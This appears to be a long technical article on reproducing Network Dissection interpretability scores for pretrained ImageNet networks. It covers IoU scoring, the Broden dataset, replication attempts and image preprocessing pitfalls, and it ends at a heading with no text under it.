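# Reproducing Published Interpretability Results on Pretrained ImageNet Networks

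## What a dissection score measures and what it means to reproduce one

Network Dissection labels the individual parts of an image-recognition network with words such as "dog", "wheel" or "striped" and scores how well each word fits. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and measured a network's interpretability by the number of different words its parts match. Others have since repeated the measurement, often with different results. Whether a difference matters depends on what they set out to reproduce, which could be a count, a ranking of networks, or a general claim about how networks represent images.

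### Networks, units and labels

A convolutional neural network passes an image through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input, and each filter produces one channel of output, which this field calls a unit. For a given image, a unit outputs a grid of numbers, its activation map, with high values where the filter matches its input. The grid is coarse. In AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers, each of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer (conv5) turns an image of 227 by 227 pixels into a grid of 13 by 13 values.

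Most people who study these networks download a pretrained one instead of training their own. A pretrained network consists of an architecture, the plan of its layers (such as AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet or ResNet-152), and a checkpoint, a file of trained weights. The usual training data is ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 object classes. Much of the dissection work also uses networks trained on Places205 or Places365, collections of scenes such as kitchens and coasts.

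Researchers who looked at the image patches that most excite a unit had noticed that some units respond to one recognisable thing. One unit in a scene classifier responded to table lamps, although the classifier's training labels named only the scene. On their project page, Bau and colleagues write that such units "hint that deep networks may not be completely opaque black boxes", and add that so far this is only a hint. But looking at patches does not produce a score, and people cannot do it for thousands of units. An earlier group had also found random mixtures of units just as easy to interpret as single units. If that were generally true, a label on a single unit would mean very little.

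### From activation map to count

The procedure starts with a probe dataset, a set of images whose contents people have labeled. Bau and colleagues built one called Broden, described below. They run every Broden image through the network and record the activation map of every unit in the layer. This step requires no training.

Network Dissection then sets a separate activation threshold T for each unit such that P(a > T) = 0.005, where a is the unit's activation at any position of its map on any image. The top 0.5% of the unit's values therefore count as active. For AlexNet's conv5 and Broden's 63,305 images, each unit has about 10.7 million values, and about 53,500 of them exceed the threshold. This is less than one grid cell per image on average, so a selective unit can be active across a good part of a few images and inactive on the rest.

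The next step enlarges the 13 by 13 map to the size of the label mask, so that its values line up with the labelled pixels. Bau and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring values, and they anchor each value at the centre of its receptive field (the patch of the image that can influence that value). Later implementations enlarge the map differently. The unit's mask then consists of every pixel where the enlarged map is at least T.

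What remains is to compare masks. Write M(k, x) for the mask of unit k on image x, and L(c, x) for the concept mask, the pixels of x that carry the label c. The score is the intersection over union:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(k, x) ∩ L(c, x)| / Σ |M(k, x) ∪ L(c, x)|

The vertical bars denote pixel counts. Both sums run over the dataset before the division, so the result is one ratio for all of Broden, not an average of per-image ratios. The sums leave out images with no labels in c's category. If c is an object, for example, they leave out a close-up of fabric because nobody marked objects in it.

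Take a toy dataset of four images with 100 pixels each, and the concept "dog":

| Image | Pixels in the unit's mask | Pixels labelled "dog" | Shared | In either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Cat | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Dog that the unit misses | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Fabric, no object labels | 30 | none | left out | left out |

The score is 10 / (40 + 10 + 50) = 0.10. If the fabric had counted, it would have been 10 / 130, or 0.077. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04, so this unit is a dog detector. If it also scored 0.06 for "grass", they would keep only "dog", the top-ranked label. Finally, they count the distinct concepts that have at least one detector in the layer and call this the number of unique detectors, so ten dog detectors add only one to it.

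A cutoff of 0.04 is low. Two masks of equal size pass it if they share about 8% of their pixels. Even the units that Bau and colleagues chose to display on the project page, from networks trained on Places365, score only between 0.058 (a unit labeled "train" in VGG-16) and 0.293 (a unit labeled "train" in ResNet-152). Scores are low partly because each unit is active on so few pixels. A unit that is active on 0.5% of the pixels, all of them inside the concept, scores only 0.04 if the concept covers an eighth of the pixels. The real figures vary somewhat, because the active share differs between subsets of images and changes when the activation map is enlarged. A low score can therefore mean that the unit matches the concept poorly, or that it accurately marks a small part of a large region.

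Bau and colleagues tested whether people agree with the labels. They showed raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, 15 images per unit with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. The test used an AlexNet trained on Places205 and included only units that already had a human-written description which raters had accepted. In conv5, where 194 of the 256 units qualified, raters accepted 71% of the dissection labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer journal version, splits the conv5 figure for dissection labels by category, with 75% accepted for units that detect objects and 39% for those that detect textures. A texture label therefore deserves much less trust than an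 object label, although both add one to the count.

The word "detector" also implies more than the score measures. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) took units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that dissection had labelled as object detectors and tested how well they classify objects. The units had low hit rates and high false-alarm rates, and the researchers concluded that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. That is a fair objection to the name, but it doesn't invalidate the IoU, which measures pixel overlap on Broden rather than reliable classification. A unit can easily exceed an IoU of 0.04 and still classify objects poorly.

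### What Broden contains

Broden stands for "broadly and densely labeled dataset". Bau and colleagues built it by merging five existing collections and generated the colour labels automatically, giving each pixel one of eleven common colour names.

| Category | Where the labels come from | Average images per class | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | ADE and Pascal-Context | 491 | 584 |
| Scene | ADE | 38 | 468 |
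| Part | ADE and Pascal-Part | 854 | 234 |
| Texture | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 | 47 |
| Material | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | 32 |
| Colour | automatic labelling | 59,250 | 11 |

One pixel can carry several labels. For example, a black pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg" is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. The merge drops position words and combines synonyms, except for 29 that the team judged too general (such as "machine" for "car"). Classes with fewer than ten images are excluded. Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image, while labels in the other categories apply to outlined regions. A unit can therefore match "striped" well only if it activates across most of a striped image.

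The classes in the table add up to 1,376, but both papers report 1,197 concepts, and neither explains the difference. A likely reason is that some words belong to two categories. For example, "skyscraper" appears in the team's results as both an object and a scene. Anyone who writes new code has to decide whether to treat such a word as one concept or two when counting unique detectors.

The choice of vocabulary limits every score. Zhou and colleagues point out that a unit will look uninterpretable if it responds to something Broden has no label for, such as the corner of a room, and may look uninterpretable if it responds to something narrower than any label, such as the leg of a wooden stool. They also note that the method misses concepts that several units represent jointly.

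### The published reference numbers

In the best-known result, Bau and colleagues ranked architectures by the number of unique detectors in each network's last convolutional layer: ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. In the journal version, DenseNet, a later architecture, comes between ResNet and VGG. Networks trained on Places had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet.

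The papers show most of the counts behind this ordering as bars in charts, so exact figures are scarce. On the slides for their conference talk, also titled *Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues give one for AlexNet trained on 365 scene categories: 81 of the 256 conv5 units are detectors, and they cover 40 concepts. The slide's heading says "object detectors", and this is easy to overlook. A person who counts textures, parts and colours too should expect more than 40. In a workshop paper, Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, give the same pair of numbers along with three others, again for objects only:

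| Network | Training data | Detector units | Unique detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |

For anyone working with pretrained ImageNet networks, the two ImageNet rows are the most direct targets. The ranking in the table depends on what is counted, since the Places version of ResNet has more unique detectors than the ImageNet version (84 to 75) but fewer detector units (774 to 858). Network width also affects the comparison. ResNet-152, the version in the team's other experiments, has 2,048 units in its last convolutional layer, so its 75 unique object detectors equal less than 4% of the number of units, compared with 8% for AlexNet, which has 21 for 256 units. Zhou and colleagues concede that the metric might favour large networks, and VGG ranks first when they divide unique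 detectors by the number of units. They prefer the undivided count because they want to measure how diverse the concepts are.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether random mixtures of units match concepts as well as the units themselves do. They took the vector of 256 values that conv5 of the Places205 AlexNet outputs at each position and multiplied it by a random rotation matrix Q, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, because multiplying by the transpose of Q undoes it. A network that undid the rotation before its later layers would classify every image exactly as before. If concepts lay in arbitrary directions, the rotated layer should match about as many concepts as the original. Instead, the rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, and partial rotations reduced the number by less.

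This is good evidence that the original units are special, at least by this measure. But the 80% figure comes from a single network trained on scenes. In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times each on a Places365 AlexNet and an ImageNet AlexNet, and the count fell in both, more steeply for Places365. They also retrained the top layers of the Places365 network and got 51.7% accuracy with rotated features and 51.9% with unrotated ones, so the rotated features had fewer labels but were almost as useful for classification.

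The most detailed targets are the report pages on the project site, one per layer, which give every unit's best label and score. One that MIT CSAIL, the team's laboratory, hosts for a conv3 layer opens with the tally "101/384 units covering 38 concepts". Of those 101 units, 57 carry texture labels, so a wrong treatment of textures would wreck the count for this layer. The printed scores are rounded: a further 23 units appear with an IoU of 0.04 but fall just short of the cutoff, and a reader who tallied them from the page would arrive at 124. (The page counts scores of at least 0.04 where the paper asks for more than 0.04, which makes almost no difference before rounding.)

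### Kinds of reproduction

The least ambitious way to reproduce these targets is to re-run the released code on the same checkpoint and data. The MIT group's GitHub account, CSAILVision, provides a script that runs all the phases in Caffe, the software framework used in the original study, and other scripts that download Broden and the models. If a re-run doesn't match the published number, the likely cause is a problem in the environment or the files, or a published number that came from a different version of the code.

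A re-implementation uses new code, either written from the paper's description or ported to another framework. It tests whether the description is complete, and small gaps show up quickly. For instance, Bau and colleagues define the top 0.5% over positions in the activation map, while Zhou, Bau and Torralba refer to 0.5% of the pixels, which a reader could take to mean pixels of the enlarged map. The original team has ported its own method to PyTorch, now the more common framework, as CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*. In 2020 the team released another repository with what the project page calls "updated code and methods". A report of a re-run should therefore name the repository, because "the authors' code" could mean more than one.

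A test on a different checkpoint shows whether a finding carries over to other weights, so a different count does not mean the reproduction failed. Two of MIT CSAIL's report pages give an idea of the size of the difference. They cover conv5 of the same Places205 AlexNet at different points in its training. One lists 99 detectors for 61 concepts and the other 102 for 64, and individual units look much alike in both (unit 74 is a car detector with an IoU of 0.19 each time). Bau and colleagues also trained the same architecture from new random starting weights and found similar totals. In those networks there is no reason to expect unit 74 to be the car detector, so only the totals can be compared.

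The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) defines three terms that cover some of these cases. A result is repeatable if the same team can obtain it again with its own setup, reproducible if a different team can obtain it with the original code and data, and replicable if a different team can obtain it with materials it developed independently. An outsider who re-runs the original code therefore tests reproducibility, and one who re-implements the method from the paper tests replicability. NetDissect Lite fits neither term because the same team wrote new code, and the ACM has no term for a test on different weights. The ACM swapped the meanings of "reproducibility" and "replicability" in 2020, so older papers may use them the other way round.

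The difficulty of reproducing a result also depends on the type of result. An exact number, such as 40 unique object detectors, is the hardest to reproduce because every step from the image file to the final tally has to agree. A ranking of networks stays the same if an error shifts all their scores by a similar amount, but not if the error affects only one network, such as feeding it images with the wrong colour scaling. The claim about rotation is easier to reproduce than a ranking. The counts before and after rotation come from the same network and the same code, so most mistakes affect them alike, and even a 60% drop would still confirm that the original units are special.

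Bau and colleagues state that their qualitative results are insensitive to the IoU cutoff. They say a different cutoff changes how many units count as detectors in every network, but "relative orderings remain stable". This is plausible, and it would make the choice of 0.04 harmless. But neither paper reports the counts at a second cutoff, so readers have to trust the claim or check it themselves. The claim also covers only the IoU cutoff. When Zhou and colleagues loosened the activation threshold, the labels changed, and units that had matched paintings or horses matched the colour brown instead.

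## What happened when others repeated the measurements

Bau and colleagues say on their project page that readers can use the released code to reproduce the interpretability benchmarks. Most people who later ran the code or tested its results had aims other than reproduction. One group needed dissection as a baseline for its own method, two students examined it for a course, and one user wanted labels for a home-made network. They tested parts of the 2017 results, but none of them repeated the full ranking of architectures. Other researchers have formally studied the reproducibility of related methods, with results ranging from success to almost complete failure.

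### Two copies of VGG-16

CSAILVision, the original team, warns users of NetDissect Lite, its PyTorch port, that results will be "slightly different" from the original because the port enlarges activation maps with a faster function. It gives no figure for the difference, so a user whose count is five concepts off can't tell from the documentation whether that is normal. The port is still an obvious choice for repeating the measurements because it is fast, taking about 20 minutes for a ResNet-18 and two hours for a DenseNet-161. In December 2018, however, a user reported on CSAILVision's issue list that the port was incompatible with PyTorch 0.5.0 and 1.0.0, and anyone who has to edit the code to make it run is no longer doing a pure re-run.

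The most useful numbers are in an appendix to a paper about something else. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, proposed a way to split the explanation of a classifier's decision into separate visual patterns, and used dissection as one of their baselines. They adapted NetDissect Lite and ran it on two VGG-16 networks trained on ImageNet. One came from TorchVision, the library that supplies pretrained models for PyTorch. The other was the MIT team's own model, which they converted from Caffe to PyTorch. They dissected conv4_3 and conv5_3, the last convolutional layers in the fourth and fifth blocks of the network, and counted unique detectors:

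| Category | conv4_3, TorchVision | conv4_3, MIT | conv5_3, TorchVision | conv5_3, MIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 10 | 10 | 31 | 38 |
| Part | 15 | 14 | 24 | 20 |
| Scene | 1 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Material | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Texture | 22 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 51 | 47 | 96 | 102 |
| Total without the IoU cutoff | 114 | 118 | 144 | 144 |

The totals differ by about 8% in conv4_3 and 6% in conv5_3, in opposite directions, so neither network is more interpretable in both layers. The counts within categories differ more than the totals. In conv5_3, the MIT model has more objects and textures but fewer parts and scenes, and these differences partly cancel out. Counting only objects, as in the 2017 workshop figures, gives 23% more concepts in the MIT model than in the TorchVision one.

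The last row of the table counts the best label of every unit, however low its IoU. Chormai and colleagues needed this count because their benchmark required each unit to belong to some concept. Without the cutoff, the conv4_3 counts more than double. The conv5_3 counts rise by 48 and 42, which is seven or eight times the difference between the two checkpoints. Both conv5_3 totals become 144, although the counts by category still differ (47 objects in one network and 52 in the other). Two people could therefore dissect the same VGG-16 with the same code and report 96 or 144 concepts, depending on whether they applied the cutoff.

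Chormai and colleagues describe their result for the MIT model as similar to the one on the MIT project site, and take this to indicate that their converted version does not differ from the Caffe model. The similarity is plausible, although they don't quote the original count. Their conclusion about the conversion goes too far, because a small conversion error could change some activations and still leave a similar spread of concepts. To rule that out, they would have to feed the same images to both versions and compare the outputs.

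Their comparison of two VGG-16 models also kept the code fixed and changed the weights, so it measures the effect of the checkpoint and cannot replace a systematic audit across implementations. Measuring the effect of the code would require running the original and the port on the same checkpoint and listing the units whose labels differ. Neither CSAILVision nor Chormai and colleagues provide such a list.

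The original team's broader claim, that colours and textures dominate in the lower layers while more object and part detectors emerge in conv5, held up better. In both VGG-16 networks, the number of object concepts at least triples between conv4_3 and conv5_3, and the share of textures among unique detectors falls from 43% to 25% in one and 27% in the other. These changes are much larger than the differences between the two checkpoints.

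The object counts also roughly fit the published ranking of architectures. Zhou and colleagues counted 21 unique object detectors in AlexNet and 75 in ResNet, both trained on ImageNet, and VGG-16 falls between them with 31 or 38. This is a rough check because the counts come from different code. Still, for VGG-16 to fall to AlexNet's level, the port would have to be overstating the TorchVision count by almost half.

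The IoU formula in Chormai and colleagues' appendix could mislead anyone who wrote new code from it, because it covers only images that contain the concept. Zhou and colleagues use all images that have at least one label in the same category, so a "dog" unit scores lower if it is active on a photograph of a cat. In the earlier toy dataset of four images, the printed formula excludes the cat and raises the score from 10/100 to 10/90, or from 0.10 to 0.11. On Broden the increase could be much larger, because most images with object labels don't contain any given object. Chormai and colleagues adapted the MIT team's code, so their counts may still follow the original rule.

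### Identical layers and average scores

Some repeated measurements can't confirm or contradict anything. One user trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs only 32 by 32 pixels in size, and dissected its first and thirteenth convolutional layers. Both layers gave the same ten concepts with the same number of units for each, including 19 units for "zigzagged" and 14 for "striped". The user asked whether this was right.

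The identical tallies for the first and thirteenth layers are almost certainly an error. They add up to 63 units. A standard VGG-16 has 64 units in the first layer and 512 in the thirteenth, so an exact match across all ten concepts would be an extraordinary coincidence. More likely, the second run picked up files saved by the first. The user's post doesn't give a diagnosis, but the instructions for *CLIP dissect*, a related tool for labelling units, list incorrectly cached activations as a common error. Identical results look suspicious, but stale files from an earlier checkpoint of the same layer would have produced a believable report.

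A different problem is that later papers often recompute dissection as a baseline and report the mean IoU of a sample of units, which can't be compared with the 2017 counts of distinct concepts. The paper on *Clustered Compositional Explanations*, a later labelling method, gives a mean of 0.04 for 50 random units of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. This happens to equal the detector cutoff, but it doesn't determine how many units are detectors. The mean would be 0.04 if 25 units scored 0.07 and 25 scored 0.01, which gives 25 detectors, or if 10 scored 0.12 and 40 scored 0.02, which gives only 10.

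Even the number of detectors in the sample would not be enough for a comparison. Several detectors may match the same concept, and a larger sample contains more of these repeats, so the result cannot be scaled up to a whole layer. ResNet-18 is also much smaller than the ResNet-152 the MIT team used. To apply the 2017 counting rule and compare results, a reader would need the label and IoU of every unit in a layer of a network that the MIT team also dissected.

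### The rotation claim

In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues argue that single units are special because random mixtures of units match far fewer concepts. Thomas Crosley and Wonjoon Goo, in slides of the same title for a computer vision course at the University of Texas, objected that this result depends on the rotation matrix. They asked for several rotations, with means and standard deviations. The request was fair, and the journal version by Zhou and colleagues largely meets it by repeating the rotations.

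Crosley and Goo also pointed out that a 90-degree rotation between two axes doesn't change the number of unique detectors. This is nearly right, because such a rotation swaps two units and reverses the sign of one, so at most one of the two labels could be lost. But a random rotation in 256 dimensions mixes each unit with all the others, and the chance that it does little more than swap a few units is negligible.

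The students used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, instead of re-running the rotation. For one concept at a time, they collected the activations of all units, adjusted them by each unit's overall mean and standard deviation, and looked at how much each unit contributed to the main direction. If one unit represents the concept, it should dominate that direction. Unit 502 dominated for "bird" and did not stand out for other concepts. No unit dominated for "train", and when the students looked for a pattern behind that result, they saw what might be round objects with trestles, rows of square boxes and a dog's face. They called the overall result mixed.

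That verdict is reasonable for two concepts, but it doesn't contradict the rotation result. A rotation can remove most of a layer's labels even if the network spreads some concepts, such as trains, over many units. PCA also finds the direction in which activations vary most on train images, which need not be the one that best separates trains from everything else. The students also didn't look at the layer that Bau and colleagues rotated, AlexNet's conv5, which has only 256 units and therefore no unit 502. At least one other network does have a single unit that matches trains well, the ResNet unit with an IoU of 0.293 on the project page.

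Crosley and Goo also added noise to the images at four strengths, rotated them by 10, 45 and 90 degrees, and cut them into patches that they rearranged. Their slides show example images for conv3, conv4 and conv5 but no scores that a later team could compare with its own.

MIT CSAIL's *49/384 units covering 17 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* gives anyone re-running the original rotation test a more detailed target than the 80% drop. It lists results unit by unit for a conv4 layer, and its folder name, "rotation_100", suggests a complete rotation. At least eleven of the 49 detectors are labeled "grid". A re-run on the same layer should therefore also find some detectors after rotation, many of them for the same texture, but their unit numbers would differ unless the re-run used the same random matrix.

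### Labels tested on other images

Gale and colleagues used published dissection labels instead of running their own dissection, and checked how the labelled units behave on ImageNet photographs. For "bus", they chose the unit with the highest dissection score in each of three networks, so these were the most favourable cases. ImageNet has three classes of bus (school bus, trolleybus and minibus), which makes the label easy to test.

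| Network | Training data | Mean activation, buses | Mean activation, other images | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0.0 |
| GoogLeNet | Places365 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 0.27 |
| VGG-16 | Places365 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 0.53 |

Precision here means the share of the 60 images that activate a unit most that belong to the class. An earlier definition of an object detector required a precision above 0.75, which none of the three units reaches. In the first network, some images of other things activate the "bus" unit more than any image of a bus does. But on average, all three units are at least three times as active on buses as on other images.

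The repeated measurements supported the labels as descriptions of a tendency. A unit labeled "bus" in a dissection report should respond more to buses than to most things, but the images that activate it most may not show a bus. Gale and colleagues accept that how selective a unit must be to count as an object detector is a question of terminology.

### Formal studies of related methods

Three reproducibility studies cover methods that share some of dissection's aims. Two of the methods involve training a network or part of one, and the team that repeated the third trained new networks before labelling their neurons. Random choices during training can therefore change the results of all three studies. Dissection avoids this source of variation because it scores a finished checkpoint. The three studies also aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often interpretability results fail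 to reproduce.

The worst outcome was for LICO, a training method that uses a vision-language model (a network trained on images together with text) to guide an image classifier. Lei and colleagues, who developed it, claimed in 2023 that it improves both classification and the explanations that standard tools produce. Fletcher, van der Klis and colleagues (2024) tested these claims on ResNets and Wide ResNets in *Reproducibility Study of “LICO”*. They generated explanations with established methods such as Grad-CAM and RISE, which produce heatmaps of the image regions that matter for a decision. They were "mostly unable to reproduce" the results. LICO did not consistently improve accuracy, nor did it consistently improve the explanations, whether judged by numerical measures or by eye. It may still help in particular settings.

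Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied a method closer to dissection. A concept bottleneck model translates an image into concepts that people understand, then uses those concepts to classify it. The Discover-then-Name version, which Rao and colleagues proposed in 2024, finds the concepts without human labels. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the features of a larger one so that only a few of the small network's neurons are active at a time. The larger network is CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. The method then automatically names each of the autoencoder's neurons.

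Byrman and colleagues found that the core ideas worked again, but not to the extent that Rao and colleagues had reported. Many active neurons also did not seem to match their names. This is more serious, because users read the names as the explanation of the model's decision. Byrman and colleagues then changed how the method matches names to neurons. The revised version gave significantly more interpretable concepts in a user study, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

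The most favourable result is for concept induction, which also labels single neurons. It searches a large hierarchy of concepts derived from Wikipedia for a description that fits the images that strongly excite a neuron but not those that barely excite it. In *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*, Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler repeated an earlier study of a scene classifier with 64 neurons in its dense layer, where every neuron receives input from the whole image. They trained a new ResNet50V2 instead of using the old weights. Dalal and Hitzler had also worked on the original study, so this was not an independent check.

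They tested each label on images from a web search. A label passed the first stage if at least 80% of 80 images for it activated the neuron. In the second stage, they took 20 further images and used a statistical test to check whether the neuron responded more strongly to them than to images for other labels. They did this for the original ten scene categories and for four new sets:

| Dataset | Scene categories | Images | Validation accuracy | Labels past the first stage | Labels confirmed |
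|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 (as in the original) | 10 | 6,187 | 87.50% | 19 | 15 |
| Set 2 | 10 | 983 | 75.00% | 23 | 17 |
| Set 3 | 10 | 676 | 89.06% | not stated | 15 |
| Set 4 | 30 | 7,846 | 79.05% | 19 | 19 |
| Set 5 | 50 | 8,741 | 76.88% | 8 | 7 |

The original study confirmed 19 labels, and the comparable figure for Set 1 is 15. Akkamahadevi and colleagues also call the 19 labels from their first stage "confirmed", so it is easy to compare the wrong number. They consider the replication a success and attribute the low count for Set 5 to more complex scenes and fewer images for the new categories. The method again found labels that pass its own test, both on a retrained network and on new scenes, but it did not find the same number of them.

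Neuron 22 was labeled "skyscraper" in the original and "bus and autobus" in the repeat, although the two networks had almost the same accuracy on validation images (86.46% and 87.50%). Akkamahadevi and colleagues attributed this to randomness in training and to the method's sensitivity to small differences in activation. Randomness in training is enough to explain the change, since the same unit number doesn't refer to the same unit in a newly trained network. The change is therefore not evidence against concept induction, and similar accuracy doesn't indicate that two networks have the same units.

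A neuron's label could also count as "confirmed" even if the neuron responded to most other images. The neuron labelled "bench and night table" responded to 95% of the images for its label and 80% of the others. The study also ran 19 tests on Set 1 at the 5% level, which raises the odds that a few labels passed by chance. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, would leave 10 of the 15 labels confirmed, but comparing that figure with the original 19 would require the same correction there. The replication's text and table also give different response rates for neuron 37, labelled "hill", so anyone repeating the replication will have to choose which to aim for: 90% of the hill images and 40% of the others, or 80% and 51%.

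## Image loading and preprocessing

Before a network can respond to an image, a program has to turn the image file into numbers, and two programs can get different numbers from the same file. The program decodes the file into a grid of pixels, resizes it, puts the colour channels in a fixed order, subtracts an average colour and usually divides by a standard deviation. The result is the input tensor, three grids of numbers with one for each colour channel. A pretrained network works as intended only if these steps match the ones used in its training.

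Bau and colleagues released two programs for this job, the original for Caffe and a wrapper that runs PyTorch models through the same pipeline. Most of those PyTorch models come from TorchVision, which has its own preprocessing steps. The table gives means and divisors in red, green, blue order, on the 0–255 scale of ordinary image files.

| | Original Caffe code | PyTorch wrapper | TorchVision |
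|---|---|---|---|
| First channel | blue | red | red |
| Mean subtracted | 124.69, 118.69, 109.54 | 124.69, 118.69, 109.54 | 123.68, 116.28, 103.53 |
| Divisor | none | 57.12 for all three | 58.40, 57.12, 57.38 |
| Range of the result | −125 to 145 | −2.2 to 2.5 | −2.1 to 2.6 |

CSAILVision's instructions for NetDissect Lite, the team's later PyTorch port, give the image size but not the colour order, mean or scaling, which a user has to look up in the code.

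### Decoding and resizing

Broden's photographs from ADE and OpenSurfaces are JPEG files. JPEG compression usually stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness, and decoders differ in how they fill in the missing colour and round the result. Two decoders can therefore produce pixel values a few levels apart from the same file.

Resizing can make a bigger difference. Suppose a photograph contains white lines one pixel wide with three black pixels between them, and a program shrinks it to a quarter of its width. Plain bilinear interpolation computes each new pixel from only the two old pixels nearest its centre. If a line falls on one of those two, the new pixel is about 128. If it doesn't, the new pixel is black and the lines vanish. An antialiasing filter averages over a wider stretch and gives about 64 in both cases. The problem is worst for fine patterns, so it probably affects texture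 labels more than object labels.

TorchVision's developers changed the default of the antialiasing option in their resizing functions from None to True, but hard-coded the old behaviour in their preset for video models to preserve earlier results. The option affects only image tensors, because TorchVision antialiases Pillow images regardless of the setting. Before the change, a program that converted images to tensors before resizing them could therefore produce different input from one that resized them first.

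People who download Broden avoid most of this, because Bau and colleagues resized the images in advance and offer archives at 224, 227 and 384 pixels. The user's software only has to decode them. But the team also provides a script that rebuilds Broden from its source collections, and anyone who runs it resizes every photograph again with whatever library version they have. Label maps shouldn't be averaged during resizing, because a pixel halfway between class 12 and class 14 would become class 13, which may be unrelated to either. The team's helper code for ADE copies the nearest label instead.

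Some users also have to change decoders because the code is old. The modules that build Broden read images with SciPy's imread function, which newer versions of SciPy no longer include. OpenCV has a function of the same name, but it returns the blue channel first, whereas SciPy's returned red first. Replacing SciPy's function with OpenCV's to get the code running again therefore swaps the red and blue channels.

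The published measurements of decoding and resizing effects concern classification. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, found that inconsistent decoding and resizing can change the accuracy of a normal ImageNet ResNet-50 by 1% to 5%. *SysNoise* (2023) extended this work to object detection, segmentation and language processing, and found that such mismatches between training and deployment degrade performance. Two common defences, data augmentation and adversarial training, had little effect. It also describes a training method that picks a decoder and a resizing function at random, but this can't help with dissecting a finished checkpoint. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) covers resizing in the evaluation of image generators, which is even further from dissection.

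Preprocessing differences can affect accuracy and IoU differently. If two classes are nearly tied, a tiny difference in the input can change the top-ranked class, and therefore accuracy, even if the active regions in conv5 hardly move. A classifier may also still label an image correctly after some of its units have shifted their strongest response to another part of the image. The 1% to 5% figure is a good reason to record the decoder and the resizing filter, but it can't be used to estimate how many detectors a mismatch would add or remove.

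### Colour order, mean and scale

The mean in the original script differs from TorchVision's by 1.0 in red, 2.4 in green and 6.0 in blue. TorchVision divides each channel by its standard deviation, and in those units the differences are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.10. These are small for values that range over more than four units.

The PyTorch wrapper keeps the original mean, flips the channels from blue-first to red-first, and divides every channel by 57.12 (255 × 0.224). TorchVision uses that divisor only for green. In a code comment, Bau and colleagues call the division a "hack" to "approximately normalize the input". The approximation is good, since the wrapper's result is within 0.12 of TorchVision's for any pixel value from 0 to 255.

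Other mistakes change the input far more. Take an orange pixel with values of 200 for red, 120 for green and 40 for blue:

| Recipe | First channel | Second channel | Third channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorchVision | 1.31 | 0.07 | −1.11 |
| PyTorch wrapper | 1.32 | 0.02 | −1.22 |
| TorchVision, with red and blue swapped in the image | −1.43 | 0.07 | 1.68 |
| PyTorch wrapper without the division | 75.3 | 1.3 | −69.5 |
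| TorchVision without first scaling pixels to 0–1 | 871 | 534 | 176 |

For this pixel, swapping red and blue changes the input about 25 times as much as using the wrapper's mean and divisor. The network receives a blue pixel instead of an orange one. Grey pixels stay the same, so units that respond to edges or black-and-white stripes may keep their labels, while units that depend on colour may not. Broden's colour labels come from the image file, not the input tensor, so a unit that responds to blue would be active on orange regions and could be labelled "orange".

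The reverse of the error in the last row is to feed pixels already scaled to 0–1 into the Caffe recipe. After mean subtraction, the red channel lies between −123.7 and −122.7 for every image, so the network receives almost the same input, a nearly black image, for every photograph.

The mean is also easy to copy in the wrong order. The original script lists it with blue first, as 109.54, 118.69, 124.69. Pasting these numbers into a program that expects red first shifts the red channel by 0.24 standard deviations and the blue channel by 0.37. This error is much milder than swapping the channels themselves, so it is harder to notice.

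The original Caffe script has an option for setting a different mean, but it doesn't work. After reading the user's value, the script checks whether to apply the built-in mean, and an error in that check means it always does. The problem is visible in the log, where the script prints the mean it uses. The released pipeline therefore subtracts the same three numbers for every network, whether it was trained on ImageNet or Places. If the published counts came from this script, anyone who wants to match them should keep its mean, even though it isn't quite right for an ImageNet network. The training mean is the better choice for measuring the network under the conditions of its training.

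A network converted from Caffe to PyTorch still needs input in Caffe's format, unless the conversion also reordered and rescaled the first layer's weights. Chormai and colleagues' two VGG-16 networks therefore need different preprocessing. If the converted network received the wrapper's input, the colour channels would be swapped and the values would be 57 times too small.

CLIP's preprocessing could also be applied to an ImageNet network by mistake. *CLIP dissect* runs each image through both CLIP and the network under study, and relies on users who add their own network to supply the right preprocessing. For CLIP, the code divides the three colour channels by about 68.5, 66.6 and 70.3 on the 0–255 scale. With this scaling, an ImageNet network would receive values 14% to 18% closer to zero than in training. CLIP's code also resizes images with bicubic interpolation, which uses more neighbouring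 pixels than bilinear interpolation.

### Why a wrong scale can look right

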